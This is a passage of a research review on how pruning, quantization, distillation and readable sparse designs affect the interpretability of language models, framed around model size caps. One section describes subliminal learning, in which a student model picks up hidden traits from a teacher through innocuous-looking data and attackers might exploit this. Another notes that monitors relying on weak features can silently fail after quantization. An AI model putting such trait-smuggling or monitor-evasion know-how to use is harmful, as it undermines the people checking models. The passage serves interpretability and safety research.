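The team tested all three methods on four models with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters. Removing half of Gemma 2 2B's weights reduced the variance that the old SAEs explained, averaged over layers, from 88.1% to 79.3% with magnitude pruning, 86.3% with Wanda and 84.7% with SparseGPT. Magnitude pruning was clearly the worst, as the theory predicts, but SparseGPT did slightly worse than Wanda on this measure.

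Some failures were more serious than the overall scores suggested. In the middle layers, magnitude pruning lowered a score for how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions only from 0.989 to 0.964, but it lowered a measure of selective control by 79%. Selective control means that switching off the features for one concept affects that concept and leaves others alone. Wanda lowered the same measure by 28%. Someone who checked only the overall score could easily believe that the old SAE still worked, even though many of the changes they made with it would fail to affect the intended concept or would also affect others.

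The middle layers were the most sensitive, although pruning disturbed their outputs the least. Gupte and colleagues think damage from earlier layers carries over into them. When they removed fewer weights from the early layers and more from the later ones, keeping the total number removed the same, perplexity under Wanda fell from 212 to 148. They didn't report whether the old SAEs also worked better on this version.

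A good fit can also be misleading. Borobia and colleagues applied a published SAE to Gemma 3 1B. It left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the intact model, and only 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights. Based on such results, they recommend that developers who prune with Wanda keep using their existing SAEs. But they also report that the pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020, which means it could hardly predict text. The SAE may still have fitted well because a few enormous activations made up most of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in many of the models they studied.

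### Old SAEs on quantized models

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through original and quantized versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and used published SAEs to measure feature activity in both. For each feature active on more than 0.1% of tokens, Duan calculated the correlation between its activity in the two versions. Duan classified features with a correlation above 0.9 as surviving, those between 0.5 and 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged.

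| Bits per weight | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity | Pythia: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% |

Most features degrade well before they are lost. At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features had degraded but none counted as damaged. Perplexity was a poor measure of these changes, improving at 7 bits even though 18.7% of the features had degraded. When Duan gave the model more preceding text for each prediction, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, by 3.5%.

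Rounding probably didn't really improve the model. The intact Gemma's perplexity was very high for a model of this kind, at 459 in the main test and 46 with more context, and rounding might have partly offset some problem in the set-up. Duan suggests that rounding may act as mild regularization, stopping the model from relying too much on fine details of its training, but does not establish the cause. Even so, the results show that stable perplexity doesn't guarantee that the features an old SAE reads are unchanged.

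The survival rates also depend on the layer and on the cut-off Duan used to count a feature as surviving. In Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survived with a cut-off of 0.8, but 44% did with a cut-off of 0.95. In the same model, 99.95% of features survived at layer 2 but only 62.4% at layer 4, which suggests that rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

Strong features survived quantization much more often than weak ones. Duan divided Gemma's features into four groups by their highest activation. At 6 bits, 5% of the weakest group survived, compared with 92% of the strongest. This is probably because rounding acts like noise and obscures weak signals. A monitor that relied on a weakly active feature could therefore stop working on a quantized model without a noticeable change in perplexity.

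Pruning mostly affected the same features as rounding. Duan set magnitude pruning at about 16% to 18% of the weights to bring each model's perplexity close to its 6-bit level. In Gemma, rounding left 49% of features below the survival cut-off and pruning left 61%. Of the features that failed under at least one method, 79% failed under both. Together, these figures mean that practically every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

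Common features were also more vulnerable than rare ones under both methods. This supports the pattern Borobia and colleagues found, and a shared random seed can't explain it, because Duan used the same SAE throughout. But Duan excluded the very rarest features.

A model's knowledge of rare things may still degrade even if its rare features survive. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. The paper suggests this happens because defining a word means combining several features, and slight blurring in each adds up.

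*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) examined neurons directly, so its results don't depend on how well an old SAE fits. The share of neurons that were almost never active hardly changed at 8 or 4 bits. Singh and Sajjad also counted the neurons that contributed most to each model's answers on a set of yes-or-no questions. Going from 16 to 4 bits raised this number from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 but lowered it from 1,487 to 1,113 in the larger Mistral-7B. These counts don't show a consistent trend toward answers depending on more neurons, which would make models harder to interpret.

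### From shrunken models to models trained small

Most of these experiments test whether interpretability tools made for the original model still work on the pruned or quantized version. That matters when developers study a full-size model and release a compressed one, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model trained small from the start is harder to interpret with tools made for it.

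The new SAEs for pruned language models come closer to this case, but those models were not retrained after pruning. When Frankle and Bau retrained pruned image networks, the networks kept their interpretable units for as long as they kept their accuracy. Nobody has shown that the same holds for language models. Developers could also train a network with most of its weights at zero from the beginning, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Either method could produce different features from those that remain after pruning.

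*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compares how six Pythia models, trained at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, respond to the same damage. The models had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers found the attention heads that retrieve "Mary" from earlier in the sentence and switched off enough of them to remove the same amount of support for "Mary" in each model, 0.5 on the scale of the model's next-token scores.

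In the smallest model, the rest of the network compensated for the whole loss, and the final preference for "Mary" was even slightly stronger than before. In the largest model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was not recovered. Much of the recovery in the smallest model came from heads that normally suppress the answer, which suppressed it less because they had less of a signal to act on. Some of the other heads also contributed more than before. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend with size in the OPT models.

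They conclude that compression that does almost no harm to a small model can do significant harm to a large one. The results above come mostly from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the largest models.

Self-repair also makes circuits in small models harder to find, because researchers often identify a circuit by switching off parts of a network and seeing what changes. In the smallest Pythia model, that test would make the retrieval heads look almost unimportant, although they normally do much of the retrieval. The evidence covers only one simple task, and the smaller models had more training text per parameter. But if the pattern is general, a cap could make circuits harder to find even if it didn't make features overlap more.

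## What distillation does to a model's features

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The other two common ways to shrink a model, pruning and quantization, alter a finished large model. Distillation instead produces a separate small model that is more capable than ordinary training would make a model of its size, so it comes closest of the three to what a size cap would produce. If fitting more ability into fewer weights tangles a model's features, that tangling should appear in students.

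### How a student learns from a teacher

The original form of distillation has three steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and collect the scores they give every possible next token.
2. Divide every score z by a number T, called the temperature, and convert the results into softened probabilities:

   pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

3. Adjust the student's weights to bring its softened probabilities closer to the teacher's.

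If the teacher's only options are "dog", "puppy" and "car", and it scores them 5, 3 and 0, their probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6% at T = 1, and about 69%, 25% and 6% at T = 2. From these probabilities the student learns that "puppy" is a much better wrong answer than "car", which it could not learn from the correct answer alone.

Developers often combine this with ordinary training on the correct answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, used the loss

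(1 − α) × (error on the correct answer) + α × T² × (mismatch with the teacher)

where α sets how much the teacher counts. The factor T² makes up for the weaker corrections that softened probabilities produce.

Today developers commonly train the student on text the teacher wrote, which doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 1.2 million reasoning traces that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 all use this method.

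### Fewer components that each matter more

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, with its student DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 82 million. Both models had to continue a number sequence scattered through filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The researchers switched off attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time to find the circuit in each model, then matched components that did similar jobs.

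The student's circuit was organized differently from the teacher's. One of its feed-forward blocks did the work of two teacher blocks that helped compute the next number. The student had no counterpart to a teacher head that attended to repeated items, or to a block that pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number. It also depended far more than the teacher on the heads it kept. The table shows how much each model's preference for the right number changed when the researchers switched off one head.

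| What the head does | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers in the sequence | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the final token | −42% | −73% |
| Helps find the next number | −35% | −78% |

A circuit like the student's should be easier to find, because it has fewer components and switching one off has a large effect. The merged blocks had done the same job in the teacher, so merging them removed duplication without mixing unrelated functions. But the student was also worse at the task, and it failed completely at a second task, identifying which of two people receives an object.

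Students in a BERT pair and a Llama pair were also more fragile than their teachers. On average, switching off a component did about 2.7 times as much damage in the BERT student as in its teacher, 2.6 times as much in the Llama student and 4 times as much in DistilGPT2. Part of the difference for DistilGPT2 arises because it has half as many components as GPT-2, so the average would double even if the total damage stayed the same.

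All six models were teachers or students, so the study can't separate the effect of distillation from that of being small. Small size alone doesn't always make a model fragile in this way. Among the ordinary Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested on a different task, the smallest compensated best for lost heads.

### Evidence for tighter packing

One prediction is that a student squeezes the teacher's features into less space. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer*, using a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of its feed-forward layers has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 can be active on any token, which pushes each neuron to specialize. The researchers trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce one of these layers.

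Each student neuron was a heavy mix of teacher neurons, with about 150 of them accounting for 80% of its links to the teacher. One student neuron combined body-part words, verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". Each teacher neuron's signal was still fairly concentrated, since only about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of its links.

However, the student was one eighth as wide as its teacher and also had no limit on active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues also scored how well a written description of a neuron predicted when it would be active, where 0.5 is chance. The sparse model scored 0.866. A separately trained model of the same width without the limit scored 0.667, and one with 1,024 neurons per layer scored 0.605, though the confidence intervals for those two overlapped. Most of the mixing therefore probably came from removing the limit, which a size cap wouldn't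 require.

A student may also drop features. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimate that a layer can hold

1 ÷ (p × ln(1/p))

features per dimension, where p is the probability that a feature is active. Using an SAE, they counted 28,665 features in a middle layer of Pythia-410M, each active on about 0.76% of tokens. The formula then allows about 27 features per dimension. A student 128 dimensions wide could hold 3,446 of the teacher's features and would lose the other 25,219. Because the limit per dimension is the same at every width, a narrower student would know less but be no more crowded.

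To test this, they distilled Pythia-410M into five students with widths from 128 to 1,024. The remaining gap to the teacher's predictions fell from 1.32 to 0.59 as width increased, in the order the theory predicted. But the widest student had the same shape as the teacher and could in principle have copied it exactly, so its gap must have come from training. The batch size and number of steps imply that each student saw only about 490 million tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia. Short training could also account for some of the narrower students' gaps.

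Sarkar and Deka did not train SAEs on the students, so the numbers of lost features are predictions. Probes for six broad concepts worked nearly as well on the narrowest student as on the teacher. The French probe, for example, was 98.9% accurate on the student and 99.4% on the teacher. These broad concepts could survive whether the student packed its features more tightly or dropped thousands of finer ones.

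A missing feature doesn't prove that the student lacked space for it, either. In the toy experiments of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), even students as wide as the teacher failed to learn some of its neurons.

### Evidence for a cleaner, smaller set

The opposite prediction is that a teacher helps a student concentrate on the features that matter. The early evidence came from image models. Han and colleagues used Frankle and Bau's test to count the units that detect a labelled concept. A ResNet-18 classifier had more of these units when trained with a teacher than without one (312 versus 275), and its accuracy was higher (70.8% versus 69.9%).

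They attribute the gain to information about which classes resemble each other. Given a photo of a Border collie, the teacher also assigns some probability to other breeds, so the student learns what dogs have in common. To test this, they tried label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over all classes and so carries no information about resemblance. Accuracy still rose slightly, but the number of detectors fell to 219. A model whose teacher had the same architecture reached 316 detectors, which suggests the gain came from the softened probabilities and not from compression.

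The details fit this account less well. The distilled model gained 33 scene detectors but only 9 object detectors, although the theory is about recognising objects. A stricter count, meant to show how well the network separates concepts, rose only from 162 to 166. Czufarow and Babin (2026) later found a loss by a different measure in *Transferring Visual Explanations*. They distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 using five combinations of settings, and in every case, fine-grained maps of the pixels behind a decision scored worse than those of an undistilled ResNet-34.

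*What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compared 20 ResNet-18 students with 20 models of the same size trained without a teacher and 20 larger teachers. The students used about 60 features per image, compared with 59 for the teachers and 71 for the models trained without one. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the models trained without a teacher shared 96.

This looks like a cleaner set, but the method has two limits. It counts a feature for an image if any of the 20 models in a group uses it, so a lower count could mean that the students were more alike, not that each used fewer features. It also finds features with principal component analysis, which produces directions at right angles within each model, so it can't detect the overlapping directions that the objection to caps is about.

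Later work on language models partly agrees with Han and colleagues. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, measured how combinations of words affect a model's answer. If v is the model's score for the right answer, the interaction between "green" and "hand" is

v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

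Two words interact strongly when together they have an effect that neither has alone, as when "green hand" means a beginner. Across six distillation methods and three model families, student models relied on fewer strong interactions than models of the same size that had no teacher, including models fine-tuned on the same dataset.

These students resembled their teachers only modestly. Among the strongest tenth of interactions in the smallest GPT-2 model, the share that matched the teacher's rose from 20% to between 23% and 27%, depending on the method. Because Wang and colleagues calculate interactions from a model's outputs, their results show that the outputs depend on the input in a simpler way, but not whether features inside the model overlap less.

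### Features of distilled reasoning models

Other researchers have used crosscoders to look inside language models before and after distillation. A crosscoder is an SAE with one dictionary shared by several models. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and the relative lengths of these directions indicate which model uses the feature most.

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most features appeared in both versions, but the distilled models also had some of their own, including features for noticing a possible mistake and for checking a calculation. Strengthening one feature made a distilled model think at great length about "What is 5-1?", so at least some of these features were clear enough to be used to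 control the model's behaviour.

The effect of distillation on the structure of a model's features depended on the model's size. Baek and Tegmark tested whether pairs of words with the same relationship, such as man–woman and king–queen, differed in the same direction. At 1.5 billion parameters, the original model was generally more regular than the distilled one, but at 14 billion, the distilled model was more regular for every relationship tested. A small student might therefore gain reasoning ability without the more regular structure of a larger one, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

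The training method also affects how much a model's features change. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same models on the same problems, using either a teacher's full worked solutions or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Training on worked solutions added many specialized features and displaced many old ones, while reinforcement learning changed far less. After training on worked solutions, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 40% to 69% on a mathematics test but fell from 78% to 30% on common-sense questions. Distillation at fixed width may therefore replace features instead of adding to them.

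On-policy distillation seems to need even less change to the student's features. Yu and colleagues used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student with three teachers. No feature that was active at least 10 times in 3 million tokens appeared or disappeared, and for over 98% of the frequently used features, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20%. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mostly their own, and the student acquired none of them.

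In one of these cases the student barely changed its behaviour, so the lack of new features there is weak evidence. But in a further experiment, on-policy distillation raised average accuracy on three mathematics contests from 9.7% to 17.6% without adding features. Accuracy reached 22.0% when the student first trained on solutions its teacher had written, and that first stage added no features either. A capped model could therefore become more capable by using its existing features differently, without having to fit in new ones. However, crosscoders can miss features, and these comparisons did not measure whether the existing features overlapped more.

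### What a decisive test would compare

To choose between the two predictions, researchers would need to compare a distilled student with two other models, including one of the same size and shape trained on the same amount of text without a teacher. If the student had more features per dimension than that model, and they were harder to read separately, its extra ability would have come with tighter packing. If it had the same number or fewer, and they were easier to read, the teacher would have helped it find a cleaner set of features.

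The other is a larger ordinary model with the same ability as the student, which is the more relevant comparison if developers work around a cap. Han, Kang and Wang and their colleagues all included models of the same size as the student, but none of the studies above included a larger model with the same ability. Researchers would also have to test training on probabilities and training on text separately, since the two might affect features differently.

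### Traits that the training data doesn't reveal

Distillation can also make a student's training data a less reliable guide to what the student has learned. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

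A search of the training data for mentions of cats would find none. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the effect is hard to predict and attackers might be able to exploit it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits merely related to the teacher's.

The risk for capped models may be limited. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, which is usually not the case when a small model learns from a much larger one. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights.

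When a trait does pass to the student, interpretability tools can help find it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the activations carried the trait, and that removing it eliminated nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified hidden traits from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. Checking for such traits depends on reading the student's internals, so it would matter more if a cap made those internals harder to read.

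## Large sparse models built to be easier to read

Pruning, quantization and distillation all start from a model that nobody designed to be readable. Some researchers instead design models to be readable from the beginning, and these models often need more weights, neurons or computation than an ordinary model of the same ability. If extra size can make a model more readable, a cap could make models harder to understand by ruling out these designs, even if ordinary small models are no more entangled than ordinary large ones.

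### Cleaner neurons and hidden features

An early attempt changed a single step in the feed-forward block. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function, which treats each neuron separately, with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

If four neurons each have a value of 3, each ends up with 0.75. If one neuron has a value of 3 and the other three have 0, the active one ends up with about 2.6. Spreading a feature over several neurons therefore weakens it, so training favors putting each feature on its own neuron.

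According to Anthropic's summary, this change significantly increased the share of neurons that seemed to match a concept people could name, with little or no loss in performance. But Elhage and colleagues also found signs that it made some features clearer by hiding others. A network of the same size that performs as well as before still has to represent the other features it needs somewhere. The researchers suspected that many essential features were now harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone who looked only at the easily interpreted neurons might wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

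Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied why neurons become mixed. In their toy models, training could end with clean or mixed neurons, depending on the path it took, and they could push it towards clean ones by adjusting the neurons' biases. Wider layers also produced more neurons that responded to a single feature.

### Training with most weights at zero

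In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between neurons instead. When features overlap, a weight that connects one pair of features also connects other features that are unrelated to each other. Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that setting most weights to zero is a very straightforward way to ensure these unwanted connections are absent.

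The team, at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary transformer and update its weights in the usual way.
2. After each update, keep the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero.
3. Over the first half of training, gradually reduce the number of weights kept until it reaches the target.

In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. These models learn to work with few connections during training, unlike models that developers prune afterward. A weight that drops to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

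To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads or writes one dimension of the activation vector. They trained the switches to keep the task's loss low with as few nodes as possible, and fixed every switched-off node at its average activation. The connections among the remaining nodes form the circuit, and the researchers treated a circuit with fewer connections as more interpretable.

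The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models (models with no forced zeros) that predicted code about equally well. When the team removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

### A circuit with nine connections

One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model's whole circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

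1. An early feed-forward block reads the opening mark with two neurons. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it records that a string starts here. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one a single mark.

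The two neurons and two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Only some of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text.

Another circuit decides whether a list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. This is unusually strong evidence for their explanation, because they used it to correctly predict behaviour that had played no part in finding the circuit. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

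However, the bracket circuit is harder to isolate because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also chose the circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### More width for the same number of weights

The result most relevant to caps is that when Gao and colleagues made these models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the predictions got better. The wider model had fewer connections per neuron, and training had more choice about where to put them. Making the weights sparser at a fixed total size also gave smaller circuits, but it made the predictions worse.

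The choice of which weights are nonzero can itself store information. Their positions can encode about 5 bits per nonzero weight if 1 weight in 10 is nonzero, and about 11 bits if 1 in 1,000 is. Two models with the same number of nonzero weights can therefore have quite different capacities.

Kong and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they split neurons in small networks. To see why this helps, suppose each feature depends on four inputs, and two features collide when all eight inputs reach the same neuron. If each neuron is split in two, with half of its inputs going to each at random, the chance that all eight reach a given new neuron is 1 in 256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls 128-fold.

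In their experiments, accuracy rose with each feature's share of a dimension. On one image task, splitting the neurons of a 32-neuron network made it as accurate as a dense network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. The benefit shrank as the original network got wider, unless the task also got harder. Adding neurons wasn't enough by itself, since the networks generally did worse when the new neurons shared inputs instead of dividing them.

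Gao and colleagues also report that training their sparse models on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Training longer to make up for a parameter cap could therefore make models harder to interpret. However, the evidence comes only from small models trained on code, and they mention it briefly.

### Whether the small circuits describe the model

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, but on one of the three tasks only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

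Drori then tried the method on a nonsense task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10. Small circuits can therefore be partly a product of the search, which can combine leftover parts of a model in ways the whole model never does.

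The circuits also behaved differently from the model on new sentences. In "when Peter waved, Kim thanked", the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They probably relied on a shortcut, predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

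Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average value, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. Drori blames the search method and says the results reveal little about whether training sparse models is a good idea. But Gao and colleagues' 16-fold figure depends on a very similar search, so a stricter method might give a different figure. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), which studies models with about 416 million parameters and up to 90% of their weights at zero, raises the same concern in its title.

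Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits altogether and tested whether they could explain single weights:

1. Set one nonzero weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model read the text around those tokens and write about 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark".
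3. For each rule, restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't, and measure the loss both times.

A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens. In the strictest version of the test, it has to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

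| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and training text. The share of weights with a reliable explanation was about six times as large in the sparse one. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions passed the strictest test. Most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still have no reliable short explanation. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not everything it does. The test was limited to feed-forward blocks.

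### What the designs cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of the extra computation comes from hardware limits. An H100, a common AI chip, can do nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion in the units that handle scattered ones. Many neurons also become inactive during training, which wastes some of the computation.

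Better software could reduce the compute that sparse models need, but the team expects them never to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and current language models have far more. They hope to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones.

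Other designs are much more efficient. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) builds something like an SAE into the model. Before each feed-forward block, the model has to rewrite its activation vector using a few directions from a very large fixed set. A simple rule generates each direction from its index number, so the model doesn't have to store the set. The rule also guarantees that the overlap between any two directions is at most 2/√m + 1/m, which is about 0.045 at a width of m = 2,048.

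Mack and colleagues' largest model has 1.3 billion parameters. It needed 20 billion training tokens to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion. They put the total cost at 8 to 14 times that of a dense model. On tests of finding known concepts, the readable model did at least as well as a dense model with a sparse autoencoder added afterwards, and it did better on tests of using features to change the model's behaviour.

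Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs report giving up even less to make their 8-billion-parameter model easier to read, using a built-in layer of named concepts. The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters, a share they expect to fall below 1% in the largest models. The model scored within about 10% of the average for similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the layer sits just before the output, so it reveals which concepts a prediction draws on and much less about how earlier layers computed them.

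*Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a readable version of a model that matches images with text. This version has a sparse layer 72 times wider than the original output, which increased the number of parameters in the image-processing part by 14%.

Ordinary models may also be easier to interpret than researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its feed-forward neurons as with SAE features. If so, there is less reason to use a hundred times as much compute to get clean circuits.

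### Experts that handle different tokens

One sparse design is already common because it saves computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model might hold 30 billion weights but use only 3 billion on any one token. This differs from the sparsity Gao and colleagues studied, because most of the model's weights aren't zero.

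Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, adapted the toy model of superposition to mixture-of-experts networks. They gave every network 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. One network was dense, and the others split the dimensions evenly among 4, 10 or 20 experts. To measure crowding in the dense network, they added up the squared lengths of its feature directions and divided by the number of dimensions. For the others, they averaged this measure over the experts, weighted by how often each was in use, and adjusted for the number of experts active at once.

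The dense network had the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts had fewer. The paper's definition doesn't make it entirely clear whether the adjustment itself lowers the scores of networks that use several experts at once. Such an effect can't explain the result for the network with 4 experts, which used only one at a time and still had fewer features per dimension than the dense network.

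Part of the reason is that features in different experts don't interfere if only one expert is active. But the mixture-of-experts networks also tended to learn only about one feature per dimension, while the dense network learned more. In a smaller example with 6 dimensions in total, the dense network represented 10 features and a network with three experts represented 8. With the total number of weights fixed, the mixture-of-experts networks had cleaner features but a somewhat higher loss, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

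In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested the idea on 12 real language models. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code, from one or a few neurons. Single neurons in experts usually predicted the concepts much better than those in dense models that use a similar number of weights per token.

The same was true when the total number of weights was similar. OLMoE has about 7 billion weights and uses 1 billion per token, and its neurons were cleaner than those of the dense OLMo-7B. Models that used a smaller share of their experts on each token also tended to have cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts per token, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral, which uses a quarter.

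The test favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also reported the best result for each concept across all layers and experts, which gives a model with many experts far more chances of a good result. The models' advantage may therefore be smaller than it looks.

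Experts could also reduce the number of parts to explain. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of whole experts instead of individual neurons. Many experts performed quite specific tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. Each label covers many weights, though it doesn't explain how the expert performs the task.

### Which weights a cap counts

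The effect of a cap on these designs depends on whether it counts all weights or only nonzero ones. Suppose a weight-sparse model has 10 billion weights, of which 1 in 1,000, or 10 million, are nonzero. Under a cap of 10 billion total weights, this model would already be at the limit, while a dense model could have 1,000 times as many nonzero weights. If the cap counted only nonzero weights, the sparse model would count as having 10 million parameters, which would leave plenty of room to make it wider.

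A cap on active weights would count only the weights that a model uses on each token. This would help mixture-of-experts models. OLMoE, for example, would count as a 1-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion one. The cap wouldn't help weight-sparse models unless it also left out weights that are zero.

A cap on training compute would instead penalize designs that learn inefficiently, whatever their size. If the estimates from small models held at larger scales, a weight-sparse model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be only about as capable as a dense model trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴. With the same compute, Mack and colleagues' design would match a dense model trained with roughly 10²⁵. Mixture-of-experts models would do well under this rule because they need less computation for each token.

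| Design | Cap on all weights | Cap on nonzero weights | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Large penalty | Little or no penalty | Very large penalty (100 to 1,000 times the compute) |
| Mack and colleagues' design | Little penalty, since the model doesn't store its directions | Little penalty | Moderate penalty (8 to 14 times the compute) |
| Madsen and colleagues' concept layer | Small penalty (4% of weights) | Small penalty | Small penalty |
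| Mixture of experts | Some penalty | Some penalty, since most weights aren't zero | Advantage |

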